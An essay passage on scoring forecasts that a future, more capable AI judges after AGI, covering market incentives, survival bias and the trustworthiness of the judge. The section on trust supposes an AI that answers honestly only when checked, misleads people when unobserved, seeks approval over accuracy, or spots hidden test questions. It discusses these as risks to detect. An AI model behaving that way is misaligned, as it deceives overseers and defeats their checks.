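But these prices can be consistent with each other and all be wrong. Suppose the evidence justifies a price of 70 cents, but the contract trades at 30 and everyone expects it to trade at 30 next year. A trader who buys at 30 and sells next year gets 30 back. To profit, the trader has to buy again every year until the judge arrives, when the contract pays 70 cents on average. If that takes five years, the return is about 18% a year, which would attract plenty of traders. If it takes 20 years, the return is about 4% a year, and traders could probably do as well elsewhere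 with less risk.

The commenter who had suggested the chain replied that traders could correct the price gradually. If it rose from 10 cents to 20, then 30, then 40, each year's buyer would profit. But the first buyers would be relying on other traders to notice the mistake soon after they did.

The chain works better if the judge could arrive in any year. Nobody knows which year will be the last before AGI, so each market would have to pay according to the judge's answer if the judge had arrived, and according to the next market's price if not. With a 10% chance of a judge each year, a contract bought at 30 cents is worth

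0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 30 = 34 cents

on average a year later. That is a 13% gain even if the other traders never correct their mistake. With a 1% chance, the gain is only 1.3%. A chain of markets could therefore keep prices close to what the evidence justifies if AGI may be near, but probably not if it is decades away.

### The futures in which someone is judging

The commenter who doubted the value of money also pointed out that how well AGI goes affects both whether a bet pays out and who wins it. This biases forecasts on the questions people interested in AGI most want answered.

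Suppose the question is whether AI will go well, and a forecaster believes the chance is 0.7. Someone resolves the question in 80% of the futures where AI goes well, but in only 10% of those where it goes badly, because there may be no courts, no organizer or no people. The chance that AI went well, given that someone resolves the question, is

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.56 / 0.59 = 0.95

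| Forecast | Expected Brier score over all futures | Expected Brier score where someone resolves the question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.110 |
| 0.95 | 0.273 | 0.048 |

Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who wants a good score will report 0.95. A reader who took this at face value would think the risk of a bad outcome is 5%, but the forecaster believes it is 30%.

The forecaster's starting belief could easily be lower. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. With the same chances of resolution, someone with that view would do best to report an 89% chance that AI goes well.

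As with annulled questions, an organizer who knows how often each outcome leads to a resolution can undo the bias. Here the bias multiplies the odds of a good outcome by 8, so dividing the odds implied by a report of 0.95 by 8 recovers the forecaster's actual probability of about 0.70. But nobody has data on how often people resolve forecasting questions after an AI catastrophe. If the right factor were 4, a report of 0.95 would mean the forecaster's actual probability was about 0.83.

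The value of the prize creates a further bias. If money is worth half as much to the winners in a bad future as in a good one, forecasters who care about what the prize can buy will halve the weight they give bad futures. This raises the factor from 8 to 16 and the best report to 0.97.

For some questions, leaving out the futures where AI goes badly shouldn't change the average answer much. The number of lives a mask mandate would have saved in 2020, for example, has little to do with whether AI goes well. The same is true of most questions in mathematics and history. Post-AGI evaluation therefore seems better suited to questions about the past than to questions about AGI itself.

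Another option is to make questions explicitly conditional on a good future. Metaculus' *5 years after AGI* is a series of questions about what the world will look like by then. Unless a question says otherwise, forecasters are to assume that AGI has not caused extinction. A forecast of 0.95 then applies only to those futures, and it won't mislead anyone who reads the condition. The forecast would still be biased if, for instance, Metaculus were more likely to survive in futures where power is widely shared.

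Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* is a play-money market of this kind. Traders bet on the reason for an okay outcome, and the market closes in 2200. Anyone who resolves it that late will probably have the help of a far more capable AI. In the comments, one trader offered to buy another out, with the advice to "use that money on things that resolve sooner!" A long wait can discourage traders even when they are betting play money. The other trader declined, expecting a resolution soon.

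Some markets are at the opposite extreme because they can pay out only if nobody is left to collect. *AI Doom Markets* collects several bets on extinction, and in it someone announces a new market on which organization will be mainly responsible for the AI if AI wipes out humanity. Traders can make money in that market only by selling to other traders before extinction, so the price has no connection to a final answer.

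### Predicting someone smarter

Another commenter objected that forecasters would have to predict what someone smarter than they are would conclude. Gooen agreed this was an issue but was unsure how large it would be.

The gap in ability between forecaster and judge may not be a large problem for questions with a definite answer, because a forecaster can predict the judge's conclusion without reproducing its reasoning. Before Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, a mathematician could sensibly have given it a 95% chance of being true without knowing what a proof would look like.

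The same commenter observed that even AGI may not be certain of the answer and may be able to give only a probability. This is easy to handle. If the judge gives the event a probability r, the organizer can score a forecast p as the judge would expect it to score:

r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p²

As with the ordinary Brier score, a forecaster gets the best expected score by honestly reporting the average they expect for r. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is 30% and trusts the judge to be well calibrated and better informed. The judge might find strong evidence for the event and report 0.9, or strong evidence against it and report 0.1. The forecaster must expect these reports to average 0.3, because otherwise they would already have a reason to move away from 30%. For example, they could expect a one in four chance of 0.9 and a three in four chance of 0.1. Reporting 30% therefore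 gives the best expected score, however capable the judge is.

Leaving forecasts for a more capable AI to judge works poorly when the forecaster doesn't trust the judge. Suppose the forecaster would otherwise forecast 0.3, but sees a 20% chance that the judge reasons in some unfamiliar way and answers 0.9 whatever the evidence. The best forecast is then 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. A reader can't tell how much of that number reflects the forecaster's view of the event and how much reflects doubts about the judge.

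Gooen worried that such a judge's values and ways of thinking might be so different from ours that its answers would seem "arcane and useless", and that it might be dangerous for a judge to be "too smart" for questions that less intelligent beings had written. The definition of an okay outcome on Manifold shows how this could happen. The outcome must have at least 20% of the "maximum attainable cosmopolitan value", and the people alive now must not die or suffer some other awful fate. People could check for themselves whether they had survived. But to calculate 20% of the maximum, a judge would first have to decide what is valuable and how much of it the universe could hold, and a trader in 2026 has little idea what it would decide.

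A contract could ask the judge to answer as a well-informed person from the time of the forecast would after learning the relevant facts. That would keep the answer closer to what the forecasters had in mind. But part of the reason to use such a judge is that it can correct mistaken ways of thinking, which the forecasters may have on a question like moral realism, and this rule would limit that. Organizers would have to decide whether they value that correction more than an answer forecasters can understand.

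### What would make the judge trustworthy

When a current AI resolves a question, a careful person can usually check the answer by looking it up. If a far more capable AI resolved hard questions, people could check few of its answers, so they would need other reasons to trust it.

The judge must be able to find the answer and also report it honestly. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano says that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. An AI that people can't control might still resolve forecasts honestly, but they would have little reason to count on it.

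*AI for AI for Epistemics*, from the research group Forethought, describes a less dramatic failure, in which AI tools for finding the truth could steer people away from it without anyone noticing, even if the tools weren't seeking power. It expects this to be less of a problem for most forecasting, because forecasts can be checked against outcomes, but it makes an exception for very long-run forecasts, whose answers are well defined but hard to get at. It adds that an AI that did seek power might deliberately mislead people whenever they couldn't check what it told them.

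The judge should also have no stake in the answer. At one point, the leading explanation in Manifold's market, with 19%, was that something would "just work", such as training an AI on human data to be unfailingly nice and generous to weaker beings. If an AI trained that way had to resolve the market, it would be judging its own character. Questions about which company's safety methods worked, or how much power AI systems should have, raise the same problem. An organizer could leave out such questions, but they are among those people would most like a wise judge to answer.

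A judge's record on earlier questions would help show whether it is reliable. Gooen suggests starting with consistency, since a philosopher who gives wildly different answers about moral realism on different dates is hard to rely on. Consistency is easy to test, but a judge with a fixed bias would pass. The next step is to count the judge's mistakes on many questions whose answers people can check.

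A perfect score on questions with known answers would show that the judge is able and willing to answer correctly when people can check, but not that it does so when they can't. Suppose people are 80% confident that a judge is always honest, and think that otherwise it is honest only when it expects someone to check. If it then correctly answers 1,000 questions with known answers, or even 11,000, they should still be 80% confident, because either kind of judge would have done the same.

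Even an honest judge with a good record could be unreliable on other kinds of question. The questions people can check tend to be factual, and developers can train an AI on the right answers to them. For philosophical questions, they may have to train it on people's reactions. Forethought notes that people are bad at telling, in the moment, whether a conceptual argument clarifies something or is merely satisfying. An AI trained to win their approval could become persuasive instead of accurate, and its record on election results would not show this.

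The test would be harder to game if it used questions that only look uncheckable. Researchers could run a randomized trial of a policy, keep the results secret, and ask the judge to estimate the policy's effect from other data. That task is much closer to the mask question than checking election results would be. The test would still fail if the judge could tell which policies had secret trials, and a very capable AI might be able to.

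If other AIs check the judge, each checker needs checking too. Forethought asks how to ensure that subtle errors in the first systems shrink rather than compound as each system judges the next. If the checkers learned from the same human reactions as the judge, their agreement would be weak evidence that the judge is right.

Forethought also worries that people may come to rely on an early tool that doesn't deserve their trust, and that the tool might then recommend itself over better ones. A contract that named one company's future AI as judge could add to these risks. A safer contract would specify a procedure for choosing the judge, as selection rules do for current models, and require records that outsiders can inspect.

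Mathematics is the main exception, because a judge can supply a proof for other programs to check. If someone recorded a probability for the Riemann hypothesis in 2019, an organizer could now score it using the Lean proof that Alpöge published in November 2026. Claude, which helped find the proof, is far more capable than any AI from 2019, but nobody would have to trust it. Few of the broad questions in Gooen's proposal could have answers that programs can check this way.

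Researchers could still try this arrangement on a small scale. Forethought recommends training language models only on text from before a certain date, to test forecasting methods on events the models know nothing about. A model whose knowledge stopped in 1950 could forecast the answers to hard questions about the following decades. A 2026 model would act as the judge, and historians would check a sample of its decisions. This would show how well a forecaster can predict the decisions of a judge with much more knowledge and different assumptions. It would reveal less about honesty, because historians could catch many of the judge's mistakes.

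### A shorter wait

The critic who compared non-resolution to a tax assumed AGI was probably more than three years away, an assumption that was no longer safe by November 2026.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that AI sets off a runaway acceleration of AI research in the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts that chance above 50%.

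A $100 prize paid in 30 years, the limit in Gooen's proposal, is worth $23 today to someone who values $105 next year the same as $100 now. The prize is worth about $51 if the organizer pays it in 2040, and about $82 if the organizer pays it in 2030. On Patel's timeline, then, delay reduces the prize's value by less than a fifth. The organizer could remove even that loss by investing the money until the payout, as Gooen suggested. Shorter timelines also help the chain of yearly markets, because a capable judge is more likely to become available in any given year.

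They don't solve the problem of questions that never resolve, and may make it worse. Christiano sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If that happened, nobody could count on a court to enforce a forecasting contract. Gooen's figure of more than 20% was the chance that contracts would survive AGI at all, and a sudden transition would give people less time to adapt the law.

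A capable judge may also exist well before people have reason to trust it. Patel accepts that AI has progressed fastest in mathematics where answers are easy to verify. If that pattern holds more widely, AI will become superhuman at proofs and programs before it becomes a trustworthy judge of hard-to-check questions. Forecasters should base their estimate of the delay on the later date.

The contract would also need someone to decide when AI had passed the threshold. That decision would itself resolve a question people have argued about for years, and it would have to be made before the better judge took over. An organizer could avoid the argument by setting a date, such as 1 January 2035, and using the best judge available then that passed certain tests. If no judge passed, the questions would stay unresolved until one did.

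AI forecasters change the debate about effort more than shorter timelines do. A language model will spend hours researching a question that may never resolve, as long as someone pays for the computing. It doesn't need a prize, so the chance of never being scored discourages effort much less. The lack of feedback still matters, because a developer can't train a model in 2026 on scores that will arrive in 2035, when the model will be long out of date. People could use those scores to see which models and methods had been right, but only after they had made the decisions the forecasts were meant to inform.
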